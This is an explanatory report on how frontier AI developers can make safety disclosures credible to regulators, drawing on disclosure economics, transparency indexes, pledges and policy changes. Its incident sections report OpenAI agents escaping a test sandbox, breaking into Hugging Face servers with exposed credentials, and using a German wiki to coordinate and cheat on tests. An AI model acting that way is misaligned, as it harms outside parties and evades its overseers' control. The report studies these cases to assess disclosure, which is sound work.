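# How frontier AI developers can make their safety disclosures credible to regulators and auditors, and what a named safety lead adds

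## Why can a regulator or auditor not simply take a developer's word on safety?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Much of what governments, customers and the public know about the dangers of these models comes from the developers' safety disclosures, which are statements to the public, a regulator or an auditor about a model's risks, safeguards or incidents. An auditor is an outside body that checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard and reports a conclusion others can rely on. The people who write safety disclosures know far more than the people who read them, and their employers gain when readers are reassured, because regulators then impose fewer delays and customers buy. Economists call this gap in knowledge an information asymmetry. Since the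 1970s they have worked out in some detail when the less informed side can believe the better informed side, and much of that work applies to AI companies.

### Who discloses what to whom

Developers put most of their safety information into five kinds of document.

| Document | Contents | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer's own policy on which risks it measures and what it will do at each level of risk | The public |
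| System card | The tests and safeguards for a particular model, published with that model | The public |
| Risk report | The developer's written argument that the risk from its models is acceptable | The public, often with redactions; sometimes outside reviewers, who see more |
| Incident report | An account of a serious failure or harm | A regulator |
| Confidential filing | Periodic assessments of risk, including risk from models at work inside the company | A regulator |

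Some of these documents are voluntary, but the law now requires others. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main duties. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and submit quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act also provides for confidential quarterly summaries. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets incident deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and asks for a model report that describes how the developer has used the model, including to build and test other models.

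A customer may read only the system card, while an official in California reads a quarterly summary that customers don't see. An outside reviewer may see more than either. When Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, it shared existing internal documents with METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, and answered METR's questions. All of these readers still depend on what the developer chose to write down or hand over.

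### What outsiders cannot see

The training process is the part outsiders see least. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what a government would need to know about a training run: the model's architecture, the computing power, how the developer collected and filtered the data, the human feedback it used and the training objectives. The paper proposes that developers give this information only to governments, because it is commercially sensitive. Even under this generous reporting scheme, independent experts would learn about risks and safeguards but not how the developer made the model.

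Models used inside the company are nearly as hard to observe. Charnock and colleagues focus on models that do what they call privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. A faulty or compromised model doing this work could plant weaknesses in code or corrupt its successor's training data. Outsiders can test a product once it is on sale, but they have no comparable way to find out how many hours an internal model runs without human steering, or what share of its changes to the training system a human expert reviews. Neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies exactly what a developer must tell them about this.

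Published test results also leave gaps. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, or enough detail to judge whether its result holds under other conditions. Readers also cannot tell whether the developer softened or withheld an unfavourable finding. Kolt and colleagues noted in 2024 that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covered tangible harms from deployed systems. It left out near misses, which outsiders may not witness when they happen inside a laboratory.

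Developers have good reasons for much of this secrecy. A detailed description of a safeguard can help an attacker bypass it, and details of a training run can help a competitor. So when a disclosure leaves something out, a regulator cannot easily tell whether the developer is protecting a trade secret or hiding a problem.

### How much a bare statement can convey

A statement is cheap talk when the speaker faces the same consequences for making it whether it is true or false. "Our safeguards are adequate" is cheap talk as long as nobody can check it and the developer faces no penalty if it is wrong. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled how much such talk can convey. A sender knows a fact that the receiver does not, and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. They found that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain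 by changing its behaviour, the sender in effect names only a range within which the fact lies.

Suppose, for example, that a model's risk is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and the regulator wants a restriction exactly as strong as the risk. The developer wants the restriction to be 0.1 weaker. If the regulator believed exact figures, a developer with a risk of 0.5 would report 0.4, so the regulator, knowing this, would stop believing them. The regulator can still believe a vaguer report, in which "lower" means a risk of up to 0.7 and "higher" means anything above that. It responds to each report with the average of the range, which is 0.35 or 0.85. A developer at exactly 0.7 wants a restriction of 0.6, which is equally far from both responses. Developers below 0.7 therefore prefer to say "lower" and those above it prefer to say "higher", so both reports are truthful. The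 regulator learns which range the risk is in, but "lower" covers seven models in ten. If the developer wants the restriction to be weaker by 0.25 or more, the regulator can't rely on even these two reports.

How far a regulator can trust a developer's word depends on how closely their interests align. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 4 Cheap Talk* describes the two extremes. When the sender and receiver have identical interests, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything, but when their interests are directly opposed, the sender's messages are no more informative than babbling, the technical term for messages unrelated to the facts. Frontier developers fall between these extremes. A catastrophe with their own model would hurt them too, and to that extent a regulator can rely on what they say. But they bear only part of the harm and collect most of the revenue, and just before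 a release a developer may well want the same answer from the regulator whatever the developer's own tests have found.

### Costly signals

Actions can be credible when statements are not. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses education as its example. Suppose an employer pays 2 to workers it believes are productive and 1 to everyone else, and a year of schooling costs a productive worker 0.5 and an unproductive worker 1. If the employer pays the higher wage only to people with a year and a half of schooling, a productive worker spends 0.75 to gain 1 and enrols. An unproductive worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, so he doesn't enrol, and the employer can tell the two apart. *Signaling to Experts* restates the condition that the schooling can be pure waste, as long as it costs more for less productive workers.

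A safety disclosure is credible only if making it is harder or riskier for a developer with something to hide, however much it costs to produce. A careless developer can write a two-hundred-page system card for about the same money as a careful one, so the document's length is poor evidence of care. Letting outside investigators read internal logs and question staff is better evidence, because a developer hiding a problem risks having them find it.

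Willingness to grant access is still an imperfect signal, because access also exposes trade secrets and security arrangements. An honest company with a great deal of valuable intellectual property might therefore have more to lose from inspection than a dishonest company with little. If it refuses, the regulator has to guess why. Secure inspection procedures help because they reduce this risk for honest developers, while dishonest ones still have reason to fear what inspectors would find.

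### When silence gives a developer away, and when it does not

A developer can also hand over evidence that a reader can verify, such as the complete record of a test. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places such evidence at the opposite end of a continuum from cheap talk, in which the speaker can lie freely. The holder of verifiable evidence can withhold it but cannot falsify it. Economic theory is encouraging about this kind of disclosure. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), buyers expect that anything a salesman withholds about his product is unfavourable, and Sanford Grossman reached the same result in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981).

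Economists call it unravelling when disclosure by the best companies pushes others to disclose too. Suppose developers' safety grades run from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with equal numbers at each grade. If all of them kept quiet, a regulator would assume the average, 3. Developers with a 4 or a 5 would do better by proving their grade, so they disclose. The average among those still silent drops to 2, so developers with a 3 disclose as well. The average then drops to 1.5, so developers with a 2 follow. Only those with a 1 stay silent, and the regulator can correctly infer their grade. If this held for AI, nobody would need to compel disclosure.

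*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of theory and evidence from medicine, education and finance, lists the assumptions behind the result that sellers will disclose quality voluntarily. Frontier AI violates several of them. The result assumes that quality has a single dimension, but a model can be well protected against theft and poorly protected against misuse. It also assumes that disclosure is free, that sellers know the quality of their own product completely, and that the audience knows how quality is distributed across the market and draws the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing.

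For a regulator, the most important assumption is that everyone knows the evidence exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers hold back information that would cost their firm nothing to release because outsiders cannot be sure they have any. If half the developers in the five-grade example have never run the relevant test and cannot prove that they have not, developers with a 3, 4 or 5 still disclose, but those with a 1 or a 2 keep quiet and pass for untested. A regulator who reasons perfectly will put the average silent developer at about 2.6, because most of the silent group has no result to hide. A developer with a 1 therefore gains more than a grade and a half by saying nothing.

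A developer may also avoid learning things it would have to disclose. Dranove and Jin describe models in which a duty to disclose leads sellers to investigate less. For example, a drug company that must publish every study of side effects may run fewer studies. Charnock and colleagues see a similar danger in AI, where pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely. A requirement that developers disclose what they know is therefore weaker than it appears unless the regulator also knows which tests they should have run.

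Readers make matters worse by being too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports an experiment with 324 subjects in which one player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal or withhold it but not misstate it. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. About 95% of senders with a 4 or a 5 revealed it. Most senders with a 2 withheld it, although theory predicts they would reveal it, and they profited because receivers guessed too high when the number was withheld. Over 45 rounds, players reached full disclosure only in the version where they learned the true number after every round and took turns in both roles. General statistics about how often senders disclosed, given late in the session, did not correct the receivers'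 error.

Jin and colleagues caution that the size of the effect may differ outside the laboratory, and a specialist regulator is presumably more suspicious than an experimental subject. The finding about feedback is harder to dismiss, because a regulator seldom learns what a developer withheld, and almost never straight away. It therefore lacks the feedback that taught the players to distrust silence.

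### Reputation in repeated dealings

Developers deal with the same regulators year after year, which ought to discourage them from giving false assurances. Suppose a false assurance gains a developer *G*, outsiders later expose it with probability *p*, and the developer then loses trust worth *L*. Honesty is the better choice for the developer when *p* × *L* is greater than *G*. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, the loss has to be more than ten times the gain.

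Reputation works where failures come to light reasonably soon, outsiders can trace them to their cause, and the company values its future dealings more than what it could gain now. Dranove and Jin note that buyers often cannot connect a bad outcome to a defect even after the event. A hospital patient, for example, may never know whether the staff were at fault. Rare disasters give outsiders even less to learn from, since careless and careful developers can both go years without one. Dranove and Jin also review work on certifiers, the outside bodies that vouch for quality. In one such model, published by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque in 1992, outsiders need a long time to distinguish honest error from manipulation, and a certifier may give accurate information for a while and then exploit the trust it has earned. The same reasoning could apply to AI developers. Competition between AI companies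 also raises *G* when a launch date matters most.

Charnock and colleagues are more hopeful. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because published frameworks and reports form a written record that regulators can turn to if a claim later proves false. Such a record certainly increases the penalty for being caught, but it does much less to increase the chance of being caught. They concede that outsiders without access to internal models will struggle to confirm a report's accuracy. Records alone therefore deter lies mainly in areas where the truth would have come out anyway.

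### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how little a bare assurance is worth. Suppose 200 of 1,000 model releases (20%) have a serious problem that the developer has not yet disclosed. Developers with no problem always say their model is safe. Developers with a problem also say it is safe 90% of the time, and admit the problem the other 10%.

A regulator then hears "safe" 980 times: 800 times from developers with no problem and 180 times from developers with one. The chance of a problem after hearing the word is 180 out of 980, or about 18%. The regulator has hardly moved. (An admission, by contrast, settles the matter, since in this example only developers with a problem make one.)

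If an outside body runs a check that misses 30% of problems and never raises a false alarm, 60 of the 200 problem releases pass, as do all 800 others. The chance that a release has a problem after passing is 60 out of 860, or about 7%. If the developer also says the release is safe, and the check is equally likely to miss a problem whatever the developer says, the chance falls only slightly, to 6.3%.

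Evidence multiplies the odds of a problem by the probability of seeing that evidence if there is a problem, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is none. The odds start at 1 to 4. The developer's word multiplies them by 0.9, and the check multiplies them by 0.3. A regulator should therefore ask how often a developer with a problem would have made the same reassuring statement. If a company admitted 70% of its problems, its word would be as informative as the check.

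### Honest, competent and complete

The argument so far has assumed that the developer knows whether its system is safe, but often it does not. Suppose an honest developer reports everything it finds, but its tests miss 30% of problems. After it reports "safe", the chance of a problem is 7%, the same as after the imperfect outside check, because an honest report can be no more accurate than the tests behind it. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses internally to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic had given him access, so there is no reason to suspect concealment, but even a candid description of the system written before his work would have been wrong.

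A disclosure can also be honest and accurate about everything it covers but omit something important. If the same tests cover only half of the places where problems arise, they catch 35% of all problems instead of 70%, and the chance of a problem after a pass is 14%. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole company by one component in isolation, since harm can come from a model that the developer never releases, or from weak security around a model that behaves safely.

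A developer's safety disclosures can be dishonest, based on poor tests or incomplete, and each problem needs a different remedy. Penalties for lying do not fix poor tests, and better tests do not help if the developer publishes only half of the results. Even a regulator that is confident a developer is honest still needs to know whether its tests are sound and its disclosures complete, and those questions may be harder to answer.

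### Three routes to credibility

Developers can make their word more credible in three broad ways. The first is commitment, in which they bind themselves in advance through pledges, contracts or acceptance of legal duties, so that they lose something if a disclosure is false or missing. The second is verification, in which outsiders check the evidence, at levels of assurance that range from a review of company documents to deep access to internal systems. The third is personal reputation, in which an identified person vouches for the statement and risks their professional standing. Dranove and Jin give a precedent for the third in financial analysts who assess share offerings under their own names while working for the banks that sell them. They suggest the practice could endure if the analyst's reputation is separable from the employer's and the analyst becomes known for accuracy and lack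 of bias. Those conditions are hard to meet for a safety lead whose salary and prospects come from the company whose models are in question.

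## How accurate and complete have developers' safety disclosures been?

Several research groups have rated how much AI developers publish, and most companies score well below the maximum. Nobody has measured how often the published statements are true. That would require comparing them with developers' internal records, and these groups work almost entirely from documents that developers chose to release. The evidence on accuracy therefore comes from individual incidents in which a journalist, an outside researcher or the developer later revealed facts that earlier statements had omitted.

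### Promises made to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. Among other things, they promised to search their models for dangerous behaviour before release, to report on capabilities and limitations, and to protect their model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run. The White House created no mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

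*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) draws 30 yes-or-no indicators from the wording of the commitments. A company earned a point if something it had published by 31 December 2024 showed it had done what the indicator describes. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

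The average company earned 54% of the points according to Wang and colleagues' abstract, and 53.3% according to their results. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. On the commitment to secure model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest on it, each meeting two of the three indicators.

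A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, which doesn't show that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Companies also have security reasons for saying little on this subject, and some that scored zero hardly develop models. But at least one company had published enough to satisfy each security indicator, so the others could probably have said something without endangering themselves.

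High scores need to be read with the same care. Companies averaged 92.2% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that make neither received the points automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues say they gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted those steps. A company can therefore score well by pointing to something good while leaving out the rest.

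The companies' choices about what to publish are more revealing than their total scores. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models. OpenAI, which scored highest, did not earn the point for reporting its models' limitations. Only Google and Inflection published evidence that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse and harm. Anyone asked to rely on what a company's safety staff say would want to see that evidence first.

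### What the indexes measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose about building their main model, its properties and its use. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. Some of the fall comes from the method, because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. They also had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

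The most important gap for safety is that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability or caution the test is meant to measure, so even a correctly reported score can mislead readers.

IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the list. The large developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. If unravelling worked here, they would have followed IBM. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

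The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades safety practices as well as openness. For its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert graded the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The three companies that failed were xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

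| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House score | Wan and colleagues: change in points, 2024 to 2025 | Future of Life Institute: information sharing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | −5 | B+ |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | −14 | B− |
| Google | 76.7% | −6 | B− |
| Meta | 66.7% | −29 | D+ |

Meta comes last of these four on every measure, so its ranking is less likely to be the result of one particular method. The differences among the other three are harder to interpret. The institute's information-sharing grade depends partly on a company's stance on AI safety laws and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, so a company could publish a lot and still lose marks for its policy positions. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, so the reviewers also knew more about some companies than others.

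More seriously, the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. Its reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. But eight days before the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, models that OpenAI was testing had found a way onto the open internet, and one of the company's teams had noticed. OpenAI had not made this public, so the reviewers could not take it into account.

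### Missing and thin documentation

Some developers publish no system card (also called a model card) for widely used products. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) includes an audit of the public documents for 14 popular image and video generators. The audit found no card for several of them, including Midjourney and xAI's Grok Imagine. Among the generators with cards, only OpenAI's two Sora models had sections devoted to child safety and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The paper warns that a company may have safeguards it has not documented. Customers and regulators cannot check such safeguards from the public record.

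Having a model card is also a low standard. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, where anyone can download models and datasets. In January 2026, 498 of them had a card, but only 376, or about 75%, had fields specifically about safety. Many of these models come from small developers rather than frontier companies. The count also includes any card with a safety field, however little the field contains.

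### Four ways a disclosure can fail

A disclosure can fail in four ways, whatever the developer's motive:

- **False:** it states something untrue.
- **Omitted:** it leaves out a fact the developer knew, and that fact would have changed a reader's judgement.
- **Late:** the fact arrives after readers needed it.
- **True but misleading:** every sentence is accurate, but a reasonable reader draws the wrong conclusion.

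The same fact can move from one category to another. An omission becomes a late disclosure on the day the developer finally reveals it.

OpenAI's 2026 incidents illustrate most of these failures. The incidents involved AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, and the public learned of them out of order.

| What happened | When | When it became public | Who brought it out | Type of failure |
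|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents compromised two Hugging Face user accounts | From 13 May | September | An independent researcher | Omitted, though OpenAI disputes this |
| Models reached the internet and an OpenAI team noticed | 26 May | August | OpenAI | Late |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers | July | 21 July, as OpenAI's doing | OpenAI | Little delay once OpenAI knew |
| Agents used a German wiki as a message board | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks after OpenAI executives learned of it | Reuters | Omitted |
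| Agents may have harmed websites of governments, universities and others | During training and testing | September | OpenAI | Late, but volunteered |

Most of these failures are omissions or delays, and none depends on an outright false statement. This is unsurprising because a written record helps outsiders catch false claims but not omissions.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI disclosed its agents' breach of Hugging Face quickly once it knew about it. On 10 July, an agent found a Hugging Face user's exposed credentials online and shared them with other agents, which ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers over the following days. According to Infobae's *El incidente de agentes de OpenAI contra Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to the breach on 20 July and publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July.

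OpenAI discovered its role in the attack partly by luck. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. OpenAI staff had asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that it had already done so because an attacker had used them. For about ten days, OpenAI could not have disclosed its role, however honest it was, because it did not know it had one.

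The events before the July announcement are harder to excuse. In its full account, published on 26 August, OpenAI said that an internal team had seen models exploit a software flaw to reach the internet in late May, about eight weeks before the announcement (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Bloomberg). It conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Another warning came on 4 July, when the agents' activity caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems. According to Infobae, OpenAI rebuilt the system and resumed its cybersecurity tests, and by 8 July the agents had found a new way to communicate.

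OpenAI had earlier said that the models were running without their usual safeguards because it intended them to stay inside a sandbox, a sealed environment for tests. That probably was its intention, but the explanation was misleading. A reader would naturally assume that OpenAI had no particular reason to expect an escape, when one of its teams had already seen models get out.

OpenAI's incomplete first statement is partly defensible because the company made it one day after discovering its role in the breach. That left little time to search two months of records, and the person who drafted the statement may not have known what another team saw in May. If regulators punish every incomplete first statement, developers will wait longer before making one. But this defence weakens with time, and the fullest public account appeared five weeks after the first announcement. METR and Redwood Research,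 both outside organisations, published their own investigations on the same day as that account.

OpenAI has also changed its explanation of why the breach happened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw it mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies (ones their developer did not intend) to solve hard tasks. There is no reason to think the first explanation was dishonest. But a regulator who accepted it would have asked about passwords and software flaws, when the more important questions were how OpenAI trains its models and whether other models behave the same way.

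### What outsiders found

Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, revealed the activity of 13 May. He told Reuters he had evidence that OpenAI's agents had compromised two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Infobae, which relayed the story in mid-September, described this as an early phase that the public had not known about. There was no evidence that the agents had fully broken in at that stage.

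OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had already disclosed the incident of 13 May and had privately notified Hugging Face of the activity that Wiedermann-Moeller identified. The August report did include some early contact. Metz and Stone mention that agents began finding Hugging Face credentials around late May, which OpenAI thought was unrelated to the later breach. So this may be less a case of concealment than of a detail few readers could have noticed. A private notice helps the victim protect itself but doesn't inform regulators or customers who rely on the public timeline.

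The German wiki incident is a clearer omission. Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over the wiki and used it to cheat during tests. Insider.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek summary of that report, adds that executives had known for weeks but kept quiet while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed only after the story appeared that its agents had used wiki pages as message boards.

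Reuters is the only source for part of this account. OpenAI confirmed what the agents did, but did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited. It said that its disclosure practices needed to broaden, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour that appears in training, testing or use. The lack of a standard makes it hard for a company to decide which of many small oddities to report, but it is a weak excuse in this case because the agents had taken over somebody else's website.

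### What candour proves

OpenAI has also volunteered damaging facts. In September it announced it was notifying organisations whose systems its agents might have harmed during training and testing. Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, yapay zekanın güvenlik sınırlarını aşmasının ardından bilgilendiriyor* reports that the agents may have bypassed security measures or made services less available, and that those affected included governments, universities and other public bodies. OpenAI said it was giving them technical information to help their own inquiries.

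An admission like this is stronger evidence that a developer is candid if the fact was unlikely to come out otherwise. Suppose an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to be candid or guarded. If the victims will probably find the traces in their own records, a guarded developer has almost as much reason to confess as a candid one. If both would confess 90% of the time, a confession leaves the odds at 1 to 1. If only insiders know the fact, a candid developer might still confess 90% of the time, but a guarded one just 30%. A confession then raises the odds to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that the developer is candid.

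By this test, OpenAI's notices to outside organisations are fairly weak evidence of candour, however useful they were to the recipients. Its admission that a team had seen warning signs in May is stronger evidence, because victims could not have discovered that from server logs. But outside investigators were examining the incident, and OpenAI may have expected them to find out.

A developer that is candid about one incident may still be withholding others. If Reuters is right, OpenAI executives were keeping the wiki incident quiet while the company was explaining the Hugging Face breach. A detailed, self-critical report can make readers less likely to ask what else happened.

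Still, a regulator has good reason not to treat the developer that admits the most problems as the worst offender. If developers face press coverage and investigations when they admit a problem, but usually face no consequences when they stay silent, they will admit fewer problems. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give the public only summaries of sensitive internal practices, but accept that this cannot remove the reputational risk.

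### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

Outsiders know only about the failures that have come to light. Six known failures would mean a total of eight if three-quarters of failures come to light, but 120 if only one in 20 does. Outsiders can't tell from the known cases which total is closer to the truth.

The known cases are also unrepresentative. Hugging Face, the German wiki and the university websites all belonged to somebody other than OpenAI, so a victim or bystander might notice what happened. Outsiders seldom witness failures inside a laboratory. This is one reason OpenAI's long list of known incidents does not show that its rivals have been more honest. Companies that publish more also give outsiders more statements to check for errors, whereas Midjourney, for example, has never published a model card.

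An auditor with access to internal records could do better by checking a random sample. If it drew 60 factual statements at random from a developer's disclosures and found every one correct, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the developer's statements were false. To find omissions, it would have to draw incidents from the company's internal records and check whether the company had disclosed each one. It would still miss anything the company's staff had failed to notice or write down.

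## Can public pledges and contracts bind a developer to honest disclosure?

A developer can promise to publish its test results, report its failures or open its records to an auditor. Outsiders can rely on the promise only if breaking it would leave the developer worse off than keeping it. Much of the harm from breaking it depends on who can enforce the promise, so the table below lists commitments from easiest to hardest to abandon.

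| Commitment | Who can change or drop it | Who can enforce it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Each company that made it | Nobody, through a court | The White House accord of September 2026 |
| Company policy | The company | Usually only the company, unless a law requires it to follow the policy | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Contract | Both parties together | Either party | An agreement with an evaluator, customer or insurer |
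| Undertaking to a public authority | The company and the authority together | The authority | OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California |

These are all promises about what a company will do. Statements about what it has already done are different, because consumer protection law can penalise a company for misleading the public even when it had no duty to speak. A company may face only criticism if it promises to hire an auditor and never does, but it may face a lawsuit if it claims that an auditor approved a model when none did.

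### A public pledge: the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document about controls on the most capable models. The signatories, whom Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (2026) lists, were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to four measures:

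- **Internal controls.** It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It will also ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- **An internal team.** This team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor.** The company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
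- **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors will oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord is a voluntary statement of principles, so no regulator, customer or member of the public can take a company to court for ignoring its measures. It says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not explain how it would operate.

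A court would struggle to apply the accord even if someone could sue. The accord calls for "robust" controls but doesn't define "robust". Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026) points out that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a testing method. A company can therefore choose its own auditor, agree on a narrow set of tests and truthfully say that it has complied.

The White House accord is weakest on disclosure. The auditor reports to the company's board committee, and none of the four measures requires the company to publish the findings or send them to a regulator.

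The pledge still has some use because outsiders can check parts of it. A journalist can ask each company which auditor it has hired and which directors sit on the committee, and a refusal to answer would be informative. The companies also signed together, so a company that pays for thorough audits is less likely to lose ground to a rival that doesn't. But Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing, and the record of earlier pledges is poor. Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what companies had promised the White House in 2023 and 2024.

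OpenAI has since made a pledge that deals more directly with disclosure. *ChatGPT Turns 4* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) summarises an essay, published on 30 November 2026, in which OpenAI said it would publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI regards perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ and would like shared safety thresholds to be based partly on it. Outsiders will easily notice if OpenAI publishes no figures, but they will find it much harder to tell whether any figures it publishes are right.

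### A policy the company can rewrite: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

A safety framework is more detailed than a pledge, but the company that writes it can usually rewrite it. Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set levels of model capability and the safeguards each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready.

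Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. A developer that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals, which Anthropic thinks would make everyone less safe. It therefore turned some of the old requirements, including a demanding standard for protecting models from theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI adds that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

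Critics replied that a promise is of little use if a company drops it when keeping it becomes expensive. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises from AI companies worthless.

An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), notes that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions of the policy warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But the employee accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. In a reply to the post on the discussion site LessWrong, one reader says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy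 did bind the company. This is one person's recollection, but if it is accurate, employees were giving assurances that the document did not support, and people who believed those assurances had no way to enforce them.

Anthropic announced the change openly rather than secretly breaking its own rules. But a company can be honest about a policy and still abandon it when the temptation to cut corners is strongest. Suppose rewriting its policy would cost a developer $1 billion in lost trust and business. In a quiet year, keeping a promise to pause would cost $500 million, so the developer keeps it. When a rival is close behind, pausing would cost $3 billion, so the developer rewrites the policy.

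Commercial pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI is growing. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), a Turkish report based on US press coverage, says that Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026 and that OpenAI plans to follow in 2027. Brockman told OpenAI's staff in early December that business results would face closer scrutiny and most projects should aim to produce results within about six months.

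The old pause commitment also discouraged candid disclosure. If a company must stop work once it reports a dangerous capability, it has a strong reason to conclude that the capability is not quite dangerous. Without the commitment, Anthropic has less to lose by reporting a high risk, so it may report more candidly even though the policy now restrains it less. A promise to publish results is also much easier to keep than a promise to act on them, so companies are less likely to abandon it under competitive pressure.

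### What a developer is willing to be penalised for

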